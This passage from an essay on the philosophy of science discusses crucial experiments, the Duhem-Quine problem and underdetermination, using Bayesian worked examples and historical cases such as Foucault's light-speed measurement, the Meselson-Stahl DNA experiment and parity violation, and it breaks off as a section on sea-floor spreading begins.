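The theories disagreed about what happens to the speed of light in water. Alejandro Cassini (2015), in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales* (the Spanish text of *Crucial Experiments Vindicated*), sets out the predictions. On the emission theory, water attracts the projectiles and speeds them up. On the wave theory, the waves slow down. If c is the speed of light in air and n is the refractive index of water, which measures how strongly water bends light, the speed v in water is

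v = n × c on the emission theory, and v = c / n on the wave theory.

For water, n is about 4/3, so light should travel 4/3 as fast in water as in air if Newton was right, and 3/4 as fast if Huygens was.

In 1838 the physicist François Arago proposed a way to compare the speeds of light in air and water without measuring either. He would send two beams of light to a rapidly spinning mirror, one of them through a tube of water. The mirror would have turned slightly more by the time the slower beam arrived, so it would reflect that beam further to one side. Arago calculated that 28 metres of water and a thousand turns a second would shift the beam by one arc-minute, which was enough to measure. He promised that the result would settle "mathematically" whether light is a body or a wave.

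Technical difficulties held the experiment up until 1850, when Léon Foucault carried out a version of it, as did Hippolyte Fizeau and Louis Breguet independently. Fizeau used tubes of unequal length, chosen so that each theory in turn predicted a tie:

| Length of water tube, compared with air tube | Emission theory: time in water, compared with air | Wave theory: time in water, compared with air | What Fizeau saw |
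|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | equal | 16/9 | deflection almost twice as large for water |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | equal | no difference at any mirror speed |

Foucault also found that light is slower in water, roughly in proportion to the refractive index. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he saw only a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one. Inferring the speeds from the spots requires assumptions about mirrors and moving parts, but supporters of both theories shared those assumptions.

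Duhem agreed that the experiment refuted Newton's system of optics. But he denied that it refuted the idea of light as projectiles, because that idea implies v = n × c only when combined with an account of how water acts on the projectiles. He was confident that physicists could have built an emission theory to fit the result if they had thought it worth the trouble, though he did not build one.

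Foucault had noticed part of this problem. He wrote that even the opposite result would not necessarily have overthrown the wave theory, since one could give the ether different properties. Alejandro Cassini concludes that the experimenters already understood Duhem's point. But in the passage Cassini quotes, Foucault calls the actual result completely decisive. He describes how to save only the wave theory, perhaps because it is easier to think of ways to save a theory one likes.

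### A third possibility

Suppose that the experiment did refute the projectiles. Did light then have to be a wave? Arago's reasoning was

Either H₁ or H₂. Not H₁. Therefore, H₂.

Geometers constantly prove a statement by refuting its denial, which is valid because one of the two must be true. But "light is a swarm of projectiles" and "light is a wave in the ether" can both be false. To prove one by refuting the other, a physicist would need to know every possible hypothesis, and Duhem argued that no physicist can be sure of that.

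Duhem mentioned a third option, James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which treats light as an electrical disturbance. Light is still a wave in that theory, so it might not have troubled Arago much. Photons illustrate Duhem's point better. In quantum theory, light comes in these particles, which have no rest mass and also behave like waves. According to Alejandro Cassini, photons move at full speed through the empty space between the electrons in water, but light takes longer to get through because the electrons absorb it and re-emit it after a delay. The result of 1850 still stands, but neither of the theories Arago wanted to choose between was right, and physicists have given up both the projectiles that speed up in water and the ether.

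The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls doubt about which of several assumptions tested together has failed "holist" underdetermination, and doubt between different theories that fit the same evidence "contrastive". The dispute over the Earth's shape involved both. Jacques Cassini's complaint about the sector was holist, because it concerned which assumption to blame. The doubt between Newton's and Huygens's theories of gravity was contrastive, because both predicted a flattened Earth and even a perfect sector would not have shown which was right. Holist doubt can arise even without a rival theory. If Newton's had been the only one, people would still have wondered whether to blame a failed prediction on the theory or the sector.

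### How disputes end anyway

Duhem thought that scientific disputes eventually end, because "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments." He imagined two physicists faced with the same failed prediction. A cautious one keeps the basic theory and adds corrections, while a bold one replaces it. Neither makes a logical mistake, and either may turn out to be right. But other people can still judge the bold one hasty, or the cautious one childish for continuing to prop up a building whose columns are rotten. Duhem called the ability to judge this "good sense".

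Duhem's example was Biot, who for years had defended the emission theory against Fresnel's experiments by adding one hypothesis after another. By Duhem's account, Biot gave up the theory after Foucault's result. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

This is a fair description of how many disputes end, but it does little to help the people in them. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that it does not become clear to everyone at the same time, and that both camps usually claim to have it. He also thought that vanity and self-interest cloud it. Gillies accepts the idea but regards it as a starting point for further work. He points out that Duhem himself rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, so apparently a person can describe good sense well and still lack it.

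The encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination adds that good sense would not have led astronomers to expect that a new planet would explain the anomalies in Uranus's orbit but not those in Mercury's. That seems to ask too much of good sense. Looking for a planet was sensible both times, and astronomers learned the difference by searching. People can use good sense to choose a rescue they can check, even if they cannot tell beforehand whether it will work.

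### Quine's wider claim

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, the person has to change something, but many different changes will restore the fit. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when they go to look, could drop the belief, or they could decide that they went to the wrong street or are hallucinating. Quine thought that even the laws of logic were open to revision, and he concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may".

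Duhem had claimed much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* stresses that he said only that a failed prediction leaves it unclear where the error is, not that one can save any statement by changing others. He also restricted his argument to physics and to work that relies on its instruments. In physiology, he thought, one can cut the front root of a spinal nerve and simply see whether the part of the body it serves still moves. In 1913 he declined to follow some of his friends who had extended his argument to history and theology.

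Gillies thinks that Duhem was right to limit his thesis that hypotheses cannot be tested alone, but drew the limit in the wrong place. Physicists can test the law of refraction for glass quite directly, while chemistry and physiology surely have some deep hypotheses that nobody can test alone. Gillies also rejects Quine's claim that each test involves the whole of science, since Adams and Le Verrier did not need to assume that bees make honey from nectar to predict Neptune. Quine himself later said that a test involves only a large enough group of claims.

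Quine made a good case that people can revise their beliefs in many different ways and stay consistent with experience, but he did not argue that all these revisions are equally sensible. He thought people prefer simple revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, and he saw no deeper standard of evidence behind these preferences. The people who later cited him to show that social interests must decide scientific disputes needed the much stronger claim that the evidence never favours one revision over another.

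### Is there always a reasonable way out?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum questioned whether a losing theory can always be rescued. Larry Laudan describes two ways to reconcile a theory with a contrary result in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990). Its supporters can drop the auxiliary assumptions that led to the wrong prediction, so that the theory no longer implies anything about the matter. This always works. Or they can look for new assumptions that, together with the theory, imply what actually happened. This also always works if any assumption is allowed, because they can adopt the assumption "if the theory is true, this result will occur". But nobody has proved that non-trivial assumptions of this kind always exist. Quine conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the Duhem-Quine thesis is "untenable if taken non-trivially".

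The emission theory shows how hard it can be to find a change that rescues a theory. Alejandro Cassini suggests that its supporters could have supposed that gravity becomes repulsive at tiny distances, by just enough to slow light to c/n in water. But the theory also needed attraction to explain why a ray entering water bends towards the perpendicular. If water repelled the particles of light, they would bend the other way. The rescue would therefore need at least one more change, perhaps to the laws of motion.

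Grünbaum's objection means that a rescue is not guaranteed, but a particular theory may still have one. Poincaré found a serious rescue for Neumann. People who have just lost a test usually cannot know whether a good rescue exists, so they can reasonably spend some time looking for one.

Laudan's main objection is that a rescue can be logically possible without being reasonable. Someone who drops an auxiliary assumption to save a theory also loses everything else the assumption helped to explain, and the evidence those explanations provided. Laudan also distinguishes the claim that every theory has some equally well-supported rival from the stronger claim that all its rivals are equally well supported. The stronger claim would mean that the evidence supports a flat Earth just as strongly as a slightly flattened sphere. He leaves open whether the weaker claim is true, but argues that only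 the stronger one would make scientific method useless, and that neither Quine nor anyone else has given good grounds for it.

He uses the expeditions to Lapland and Peru as a counterexample to the stronger claim. He proposes the rule that if two theories make conflicting predictions, and one can test them without assuming either theory, one should accept the theory whose prediction is correct. By his account, everyone accepted the surveying methods, people sympathetic to Jacques Cassini's side collected the evidence, and the rule then favoured Newton's mechanics over Descartes's.

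The history was messier, because Maupertuis was an open Newtonian, Jacques Cassini challenged the way Maupertuis's party had used the sector, and the Lapland figure was badly wrong. A flattened Earth also could not decide between the two systems of mechanics, since Huygens had derived a flattened shape from swirling matter.

Still, the case supports Laudan's general point on the question of the Earth's shape alone. To make the Lapland degree shorter than the one near Paris, Jacques Cassini needed an error of about 23 arc-seconds in the right direction. That is nearly three times the fault in the sector that Leinberg later reconstructed. An error that large was logically possible, but Cassini had no evidence for it.

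A defender of Quine can answer that the rules for judging what is reasonable are part of the web of belief, so people could revise those too. This reply, which appears in the encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, shows that Laudan cannot refute Quine just by appealing to the rules of good reasoning. But it matters less in an actual dispute, where the rivals usually share most of those rules. Jacques Cassini, for example, accepted that careful surveys reveal the Earth's shape and had spent years carrying them out.

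Marcel Weber's *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009) traces Duhem's conclusion to the assumption that experimenters may use only deduction. Scientists also use inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Weber uses a famous experiment in molecular biology to argue that such an inference can give sufficient reason to prefer one of a group of hypotheses. Duhem also thought that people should judge by more than logic, so he and Weber may disagree less than they seem to. Weber is in effect trying to say what Duhem's "good sense" consists of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection to this kind of inference is that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. In 1850 the wave theory was a much better explanation than the emission theory, but it was wrong about the ether. People can still use inference to the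 best explanation to decide which of two rivals to prefer, and that is often all they need to end a dispute.

Alejandro Cassini accepts most of Duhem's logic but thinks it rules out only decisive experiments. He still considers the measurements of 1850 crucial because they confirmed one bundle of theory and auxiliary assumptions and counted against the other. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that if two bundles differ in only one hypothesis, and one bundle fails while the other passes, it is reasonably safe to blame that hypothesis. Cassini replies that a false assumption in both bundles can make the true theory fail and the false one pass.

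The errors in Lapland would have done this if they had been in the opposite direction. But Popper claimed only reasonable safety, and a shared error does this kind of damage only if it is large enough and in the right direction. How likely that is depends on the instrument, and deductive logic cannot account for that likelihood.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

None of these replies does much about Duhem's worry that the list of rivals is incomplete. Some philosophers have tried to strengthen it by arguing that every theory has a rival that makes the same predictions. Newton's physics, for example, predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, does not find such cases very troubling, because Newton's followers can leave the drift out of the theory. Other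 rivals can be constructed for any theory, for example by supposing that a powerful demon makes everything look as if the theory were true, but these cast doubt on all beliefs equally.

Stanford argues that when scientists accept a theory, there is usually a very different one that the existing evidence supports about as well but that nobody has thought of yet. The two theories don't have to make identical predictions. He argues that this has happened repeatedly. In mechanics, for example, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's. Each time, the evidence people had for the older theory also supported its successors, which nobody had yet conceived. If scientists have so often missed serious alternatives, they are probably missing some now.

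This is stronger than Duhem's version, because Duhem showed only that a missing rival is possible, while Stanford gives a reason to think there probably is one. Stanford concedes that the historical evidence is fallible. The physicists of 1850 had not thought of photons, yet they could have made the same objection one might make today, that past failures may be a poor guide because far more scientists are now looking for alternatives, with far more evidence to rule them out.

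This worry is serious for theories of what light or gravity is, but some narrower questions have a complete list of possible answers. For example, light must travel through water faster than through air, more slowly, or at the same speed. For such questions, ruling out every answer but one proves the remaining one, and the only problem left is deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails.

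Unconceived alternatives also don't help the losing side much, since they are a reason to doubt the winning theory but not to believe the losing one. In 1851 a supporter of Newton's emission theory could have correctly said that physicists would one day think of something better than waves in the ether. But light would still have been slower in water than in air, and Newton's theory required it to be faster.

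## How far should a result move someone who doubts the test?

The losing side can logically blame the instrument instead of the theory. Probability theory also accounts for how much each person trusted the theory and the instrument beforehand, and it shows how two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree widely.

### One survey, two opinions

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is

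new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that the Earth must be either flattened or elongated, and a team of surveyors reports that it is flattened. With probability u their instrument is faulty, and then their answer is no better than a coin toss. Otherwise they are right. On a flattened Earth they report flattening whenever the instrument works and half the time when it doesn't, which has a probability of 1 − u/2. On an elongated Earth they report flattening only if the instrument is faulty and the coin happens to land that way, which has a probability of u/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore

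(1 − u/2) ÷ (u/2) = (2 − u)/u.

Tess and Doug both start by giving flattening a probability of 10%. Tess thinks the instrument has a 10% chance of being faulty, so her likelihood ratio is 19. Her odds go from 1/9 to 19/9, which is a probability of about 68%. Doug puts the chance of a fault at 80%, so his likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and his probability rises to about 14%.

The report also makes both of them trust the instrument less. Tess had given a report of flattening a 14% chance, and 5 of those 14 percentage points came from cases where the instrument is faulty. Her probability that it is faulty therefore rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. Doug had given the same report a 42% chance, with 40 of the 42 points coming from a faulty instrument, so his probability rises from 80% to about 95%.

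Doug barely changes his mind and trusts the instrument even less than before, but that doesn't make him a bad loser. Tess applied the same rule, and she trusts it less too. They now disagree about the Earth because they started out disagreeing about how far to trust the instrument.

### Does a second survey help?

If a second team also reports flattening, and its faults are independent of the first team's, each person multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio again. Tess becomes about 98% confident of flattening, and her doubt about the first instrument falls from 36% to about 8%. Doug reaches only 20%. He would need six agreeing surveys to think flattening more likely than not, and fifteen to be as confident as Tess is after two.

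If the teams share a fault that gives them both the same answer, such as a mistake in a table of star positions, the second survey adds no evidence. Its result will match the first whatever the shape of the Earth.

| | Tess | Doug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault, before any report | 10% | 80% |
| Flattening, before any report | 10% | 10% |
| Flattening, after one report | 68% | 14% |
| Chance of a fault, after one report | 36% | 95% |
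| Flattening, after a second report with independent faults | 98% | 20% |
| Flattening, after a second report with the same fault | 68% | 14% |

Having independent errors matters more than repeating the measurement, which is why the Cassinis' resurvey of France supported the Lapland result so strongly.

Many real cases fall in between, and there more agreeing results can weaken the evidence. Suppose each survey has a 20% chance of a fault that makes its answer a coin toss, and there is a 1% chance that all the teams share a mistake that gives them the same coin-toss answer. One report of flattening then has a likelihood ratio of about 9, and four agreeing reports have a ratio of about 128. But fifty agreeing reports have a ratio of only about 2. With that many surveys, a few should have gone wrong by chance, so perfect agreement suggests the shared mistake. If five of the fifty had reported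 an elongated Earth, the case for flattening would be overwhelming, because the shared mistake would have made all fifty agree.

The philosopher Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives a similar example about extrasensory perception. Suppose someone in a well-run laboratory guesses a thousand playing cards without a mistake. Dorling thinks this would count against extrasensory perception, because even its defenders consider it easily disturbed, and cheating would explain a perfect score much better.

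### What kind of fault?

The coin toss was a convenient assumption, and other kinds of fault would give different results. If a faulty instrument always reported flattening, Tess's likelihood ratio would drop from 19 to 10. If the fault reversed the true answer, the ratio would be (1 − u)/u, so Tess would rise from 10% to 50% while Doug would fall to below 3%. A reversal is plausible, since the Academy's own summary of the early French surveys got the geometry backwards.

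Dorling's account of two physics experiments shows how much the kind of fault can matter. Richard Holt and John Clauser both looked for correlations that quantum theory predicts and that its rivals here, local hidden-variable theories, rule out. Holt did not find them, but Clauser did, using a slightly different apparatus. Dorling supposes that both men began with a 45% probability for quantum theory, and that they had 80% confidence in Holt's apparatus and 50% in Clauser's.

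On these figures, Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 14%. Clauser's early data, which Dorling supposes had a 1% chance of being a fluke, then raise it to 89%. The less trusted experiment counts for more because an insensitive apparatus can easily miss real correlations but will rarely produce false ones. Confidence in Holt's apparatus falls below 10%, even though Clauser had examined it and found nothing wrong. Dorling guessed at the two men's opinions, so the figures may not match what they thought. But the example shows that one should consider how a fault would have affected the result, as well as how likely the fault was.

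### How much blame does each assumption get?

In 1979 Dorling answered Duhem's question of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails by calculating how much the probability of each should fall. His main example is the Moon, which seemed to be speeding up very slowly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which people took as a triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the same observations conflicted with the theory. But astronomers hardly doubted Newton, and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

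That can look like favouritism, but Dorling argues that it was rational. He gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 90% and the auxiliary assumption 60%. He also needs to know how well Newton's rivals could explain the observations without dropping the auxiliary assumption. Most of them could not do so either, so he supposes that only about 2% of the probability belonging to the rivals went to theories that could. Then

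new odds on Newton = old odds ÷ (1 + 0.02 × odds on the auxiliary assumption) = 9 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.7.

Newton's theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, while the auxiliary assumption falls from 60% to about 0.3%. The theory still loses much less when it starts out less probable than the assumption. When Dorling tries 60% for the theory and 90% for the assumption, they fall to 56% and about 7%. The theory loses little in both cases because its rivals did no better.

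In a crucial experiment the rival does predict the result, so this protection disappears. Dorling's formula then multiplies the odds on the losing theory by the probability that the auxiliary assumption was false. Whichever was more probable beforehand, the theory or the assumption, now loses less probability, as most people would expect.

Michael Strevens reached a similar conclusion in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He considered what should happen to a theory when someone learns only that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. If their starting probabilities are t and a, and they are independent, the theory's new probability is

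t × (1 − a) / (1 − t × a).

A theory therefore gets less of the blame if it was very probable to begin with, and more if the auxiliary assumption was. Tess gave both the elongated Earth and the working instrument 90%, so under this formula each would fall to about 47%.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because a result usually does more than refute a combination of assumptions. In Tess's case, the probability of an elongated Earth actually falls to 32%, and her confidence in the instrument only to 64%. The report rules out a working instrument on an elongated Earth, but it also favours a working instrument on a flattened Earth over a faulty instrument, because the former was certain to give this report and the latter had only a 50% chance of doing so. Strevens's formula still helps show how the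 starting probabilities affect the blame, but it can get the amounts wrong.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a more basic objection in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. She argues that this approach does not show which hypothesis scientists *ought* to blame. An astronomer with different starting probabilities could run the same calculation and blame Newton's theory. Dorling admits that one can only guess how nineteenth-century scientists would have bet, though he finds that his conclusion holds for a wide range of guesses. Stephan Hartmann (2024) thinks well of Bayesian philosophy of science, but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who complained that probability theory had never produced a programme for reconstructing the history of science.

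Mayo is right that the calculation cannot supply its own starting points, but it does show what the people in a dispute need to find out. In the Moon's case, they needed to find out how strong tidal friction is and whether any rival theory could do better than Newton's.

### Will they agree in the end?

Bayesians often reply that the starting points matter less and less as evidence comes in. As Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, explain, this reply rests on theorems about the "merging of opinions". David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known one in 1962. It makes three assumptions:

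- Two people see the same endless stream of observations.
- Both change their opinions by Bayes' rule.
- Neither completely rules out anything that the other considers possible.

Each of them can then be certain that their predictions about future observations will become as close as one likes.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One person starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but they still give some statements about the long run probabilities 23 points apart. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees eventual agreement but sets no limit on how long it takes. (The coin example strictly needs a related theorem, because both people give any exact chance of heads, such as 65%, a probability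 of zero.)

Giovanni Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". This is a fair summary if the agreement is about future data, but people usually want to agree about what the data mean. Suppose Tess and Doug think that either all surveys share the same fault or none of them has it. After the first report, they both expect every later survey to report flattening. Their predictions are now identical, but Tess stays at 68% on the Earth's shape and Doug at 14%, however many surveys follow.

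That example relies on a large disagreement about the instrument. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proved that a tiny one can be enough. In the standard model, people know how often the reports are right, so they can work out the truth from a long run of reports. The paper's model lets people be slightly unsure of that rate.

Suppose that Tess is almost certain that surveys are right very close to 95% of the time, and Doug that they are right very close to 94% of the time. Each also leaves a very small probability that the share of surveys reporting flattening has nothing to do with the Earth's shape. Then thousands of surveys come in, and 95% of them report flattening. Tess expected this if the Earth is flattened, so she becomes almost certain that it is. Doug expected 94% if it is flattened and 6% if it is elongated. With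 enough surveys, chance can't explain the difference between 94% and 95%, so Doug concludes that the reports are uninformative and goes back to his original 10%. If 94% had reported flattening, Doug would have been convinced and Tess would not. Before the surveys start, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

This seems an unlikely way for people to behave. Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can persist if the probability someone gives to error rates falls slowly as the rates get more surprising, but not if it falls very fast, as in a normal distribution. They also show that the two people's opinions can be very close for a long time before they separate. In the example, it would take about two thousand surveys to tell 94% from 95% with any confidence, and there were only a handful in the eighteenth century.

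The result is more worrying for fields that have plenty of data whose relevance is in doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two economists reading an estimate that people's behaviour strongly affects their peers. The one who already thought such effects were small is more likely to call the data or methods unreliable. They also argue that more of the same evidence can eventually make people doubt that evidence. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the measurements were faulty.

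### Can this excuse any stubbornness?

If Doug can reasonably stay at 14%, it may seem that anyone who dislikes a result can claim enough doubt about the test to dismiss it. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists usually regard such resistance as a flaw in human reasoning, but that blaming an auxiliary assumption also led to the discovery of Neptune. Bayes' rule does allow a good deal of stubbornness. Someone who gives flattening a probability of exactly zero will never move, because multiplying zero odds by any number leaves them at zero.

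But doubting an instrument also implies predictions about its other results, which other people can check. Suppose Tess and Doug try the instrument on five questions to which they already know the answers, and it gets all five right. If a faulty instrument is no better than a coin toss, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, so Doug's doubt should fall from 80% to about 11%. If the surveyors then report flattening, he should move from 10% to about 65%, almost as far as Tess did at the start. Tess and Doug could disagree beforehand about the instrument's reliability, as long as they agreed that the five questions were a fair check. This is close to what Mayo recommends, although she does not think scientists need Bayes' rule to do it.

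Doug also has to be consistent about his own evidence. Suppose he was undecided until his own survey made him 90% sure that the Earth is elongated. To be moved that far, he must have put the survey's chance of a fault at no more than 20%. If he puts the chance at 80% for everyone else's surveys, he has to explain what makes his better. He might point to a larger instrument or more careful observations. But if he thinks that all surveys have an 80% chance of a fault, his own should have moved him only from 50% to 60%.

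The objection is strongest when someone makes up the doubt after seeing the result. Doug could put the chance of a fault at 10% before the survey and then, when he dislikes the answer, claim he had always put it at 80%. His calculation would look the same as an honest one. The others can catch him only if he stated his estimate before anyone knew the result.

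## Which experiments ended disputes quickly, and why?

Doubts about an instrument can keep a dispute going for years, but some experiments have ended one within months. Three well-known examples from the 1950s and 1960s concern how DNA copies itself, whether nature treats left and right alike, and whether the sea floor spreads. Five conditions might explain why these experiments worked so well:

- Both sides trusted the instrument beforehand.
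- The rival predictions differed by more than any error that people were arguing about.
- Supporters of the losing theory could not cheaply change what it predicted.
- An independent check came soon.
- Few people's reputations depended on the losing answer.

### How DNA copies itself

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is two strands wound around each other in a double helix. They suggested that the strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. Biologists call this semi-conservative replication, because each new molecule keeps one old strand.

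It was hard to see how DNA strands wrapped around each other so many times could separate. Holmes (2001), in *Meselson, Stahl, and the Replication of DNA*, credits Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, with first stating this problem clearly, in 1954. One possibility was conservative replication, in which the strands never separate and the cell builds an entirely new double helix while the old one survives whole. Another was dispersive replication, in which the strands break as they are copied, so that every strand ends up as a patchwork of old and new pieces. Delbrück had proposed a scheme involving breaks.

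Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, found a way to tell old DNA from new. They grew bacteria for 14 generations with a heavy form of nitrogen, which the bacteria built into their DNA. They then added a large excess of ordinary nitrogen, so that any new DNA would be lighter, and took samples over the next four generations.

They spun each sample for 20 hours in a salt solution, at 140,000 times the force of gravity. The solution becomes denser towards the outside, and each kind of DNA gathers in a band where the solution's density matches its own. Heavy and light DNA differed in density by less than 1%, but they formed clearly separate bands. The three hypotheses predicted different patterns:

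| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | half heavy, half light | a quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Semi-conservative | all halfway between | half halfway between, half light |
| Dispersive, with old and new evenly mixed | all halfway between | all a quarter of the way from light to heavy |
| What Meselson and Stahl saw | all halfway between | equal amounts halfway between and light |

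The single band after one generation ruled out conservative replication, which predicted one light band and one heavy band with nothing between them. The middle band lay 50% of the way from light to heavy, give or take 2%. The single band also fitted dispersive replication, but the two bands after the next generation ruled that out.

Meselson and Stahl had only recently helped to develop this use of the centrifuge, so nobody had years of experience with it. But they tested it on a known mixture of heavy and light DNA, and it separated the two.

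Meselson and Stahl got their result on how DNA replicates in October 1957, and on 8 November Meselson described it to Watson as "clean as a whistle". Holmes writes that the experiment quickly appeared to settle the question after it was published the next year. Delbrück, whose own scheme the result ruled out, submitted the paper to the journal for them.

### What was in the bands?

Meselson and Stahl were more cautious than later textbooks. They wrote that each DNA molecule contains two "subunits" that survive copying, and warned that they had not shown these to be single strands. When they heated the half-heavy DNA, it split into a heavy part and a light part, each with about half the original molecular weight. But when they heated salmon DNA, it kept its full weight, as the chemist Paul Doty had already reported. Either the salmon's strands were more tightly bound, or the bacterial molecule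 was more complicated than a double helix.

Davis (2004) reports in *Meselson and Stahl* that Meselson later regretted this caution and wished he and Stahl had had the courage to contradict Doty. Doty's instruments had not been sensitive enough to detect the change in weight. In 1960 Doty's own team showed that heating does separate the strands.

The biologist John Cairns raised a more serious doubt in 1962. As Harvard's *Doty Portrait* (2025) explains, Cairns pointed out that each molecule in the bands might be a pair of double helices. If each old helix stayed whole and paired with the new light helix it had made, the pairs would be half-heavy even though replication was conservative. Heating might then have separated the two helices in each pair rather than the two strands of a single helix. Cairns answered the objection himself by measuring the length and mass of a virus's DNA, which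 for its length had only enough mass to be one double helix.

So the bands refuted conservative replication only on the auxiliary assumption that each molecule was a single double helix. But an opponent who rejected that assumption on Cairns's grounds would have had to make a definite claim about how much DNA weighs, which a measurement could disprove. Marcel Weber uses this experiment to defend inference to the best explanation.

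### Does nature treat left and right alike?

A force conserves parity if the mirror image of any process it causes is just as possible as the process itself. By the 1950s physicists had strong evidence that electromagnetism and the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei together, conserve parity. They assumed that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, does too.

Two particles, called tau and theta, puzzled some physicists because they had the same mass and lifetime but seemed to differ in parity. They could be a single particle if the weak force did not conserve parity. Lee and Yang (1956) raised this possibility in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*. They surveyed the evidence, found that nobody had tested whether the weak force conserves parity, and proposed experiments to do so.

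One proposal was to line up the spins of radioactive nuclei and count the electrons they give off. A mirror can reverse a nucleus's spin while leaving the electron's direction unchanged. If more electrons leave against the spin than along it, the mirror image shows the opposite. Parity conservation therefore requires equal numbers in both directions. If the number of electrons leaving at an angle θ to the spin is proportional to

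1 + α cos θ,

then conservation requires α = 0. Lee and Yang's idea allowed any other value without predicting which. A result near zero would have left their idea alive, because the true α might be tiny, but a clearly different result would refute conservation.

Most physicists expected zero, and some bet on it or said they would. Wolfgang Pauli wrote, "I do not believe the Lord is a weak left-hander", and said he was ready to bet a very large sum. According to APS's *October 1956* (2022), Richard Feynman bet 50 dollars to 1, and Felix Bloch told his colleagues at Stanford that he would bet his hat. Even Lee and Yang were careful. According to slides hosted by CERN, they warned readers not to take the tau and theta argument seriously, since physicists knew so little about such particles. Less than three weeks after submitting their paper, they submitted another exploring a way to explain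 the puzzle without giving up parity.

Chien-Shiung Wu, Lee's colleague at Columbia University, heard about the idea in May 1956 and had enough data by December. In *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) grew a thin layer of radioactive cobalt on a crystal and cooled it almost to absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the nuclei. They counted electrons with the field pointing up and then down, and found that more left against the spin than along it. After correcting for scattered electrons, they estimated α at about −0.4, which means more than twice as many electrons leave directly against the spin as directly along it.

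The group also checked several ways the apparatus might have produced the effect. They used gamma rays from the same cobalt nuclei to measure how well the nuclei were aligned. As the crystal warmed over about six minutes, the imbalance in the electrons disappeared together with the alignment. When the group put cobalt on a plastic disc, where it stayed too warm to align, the imbalance did not appear, even though the magnetic surroundings were the same.

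Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich, also at Columbia, heard about Wu's early results and tried a different method. They used muons, short-lived particles that decay into electrons and, if parity fails, are produced with their spins aligned. They stopped the muons in carbon and turned their spins with a magnetic field. The electron count rose and fell as the spins turned, giving a value of about −1/3 for the equivalent of α, with an estimated error of 10%. The experiment needed neither cobalt nor extreme cold, so it was unlikely to share a fault with Wu's. Both groups' letters reached the journal on 15 January 1957. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, describes a third experiment, in which Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi studied the same muon decays with another technique and found a similar imbalance.

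Pauli received the three papers on 21 January and changed his mind. Feynman paid the bet he had lost, and Bloch, who had offered to bet his hat, remarked that he was lucky not to own one. Franklin thinks any physicist who saw the results believed them.

Even someone as sceptical as Feynman's bet implies, with odds of 50 to 1 against a violation, could reasonably have been convinced this quickly. Suppose they thought each experiment was certain to detect a real imbalance and had a 10% chance of showing a false one because of some fault. One positive result would raise their probability of a violation from 2% to only 17%. A second with independent faults would raise it to 67%, and a third to 95%. Wu's result alone might have started an argument about cold crystals, but the muon results arrived before that argument could develop.

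### Does the sea floor spread?

The dispute over continental drift was much older. Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, wrote that earth scientists had argued about it for more than 40 years, partly because nobody had a plausible account of what moved the continents. The geologist Harry Hess had suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards on both sides.

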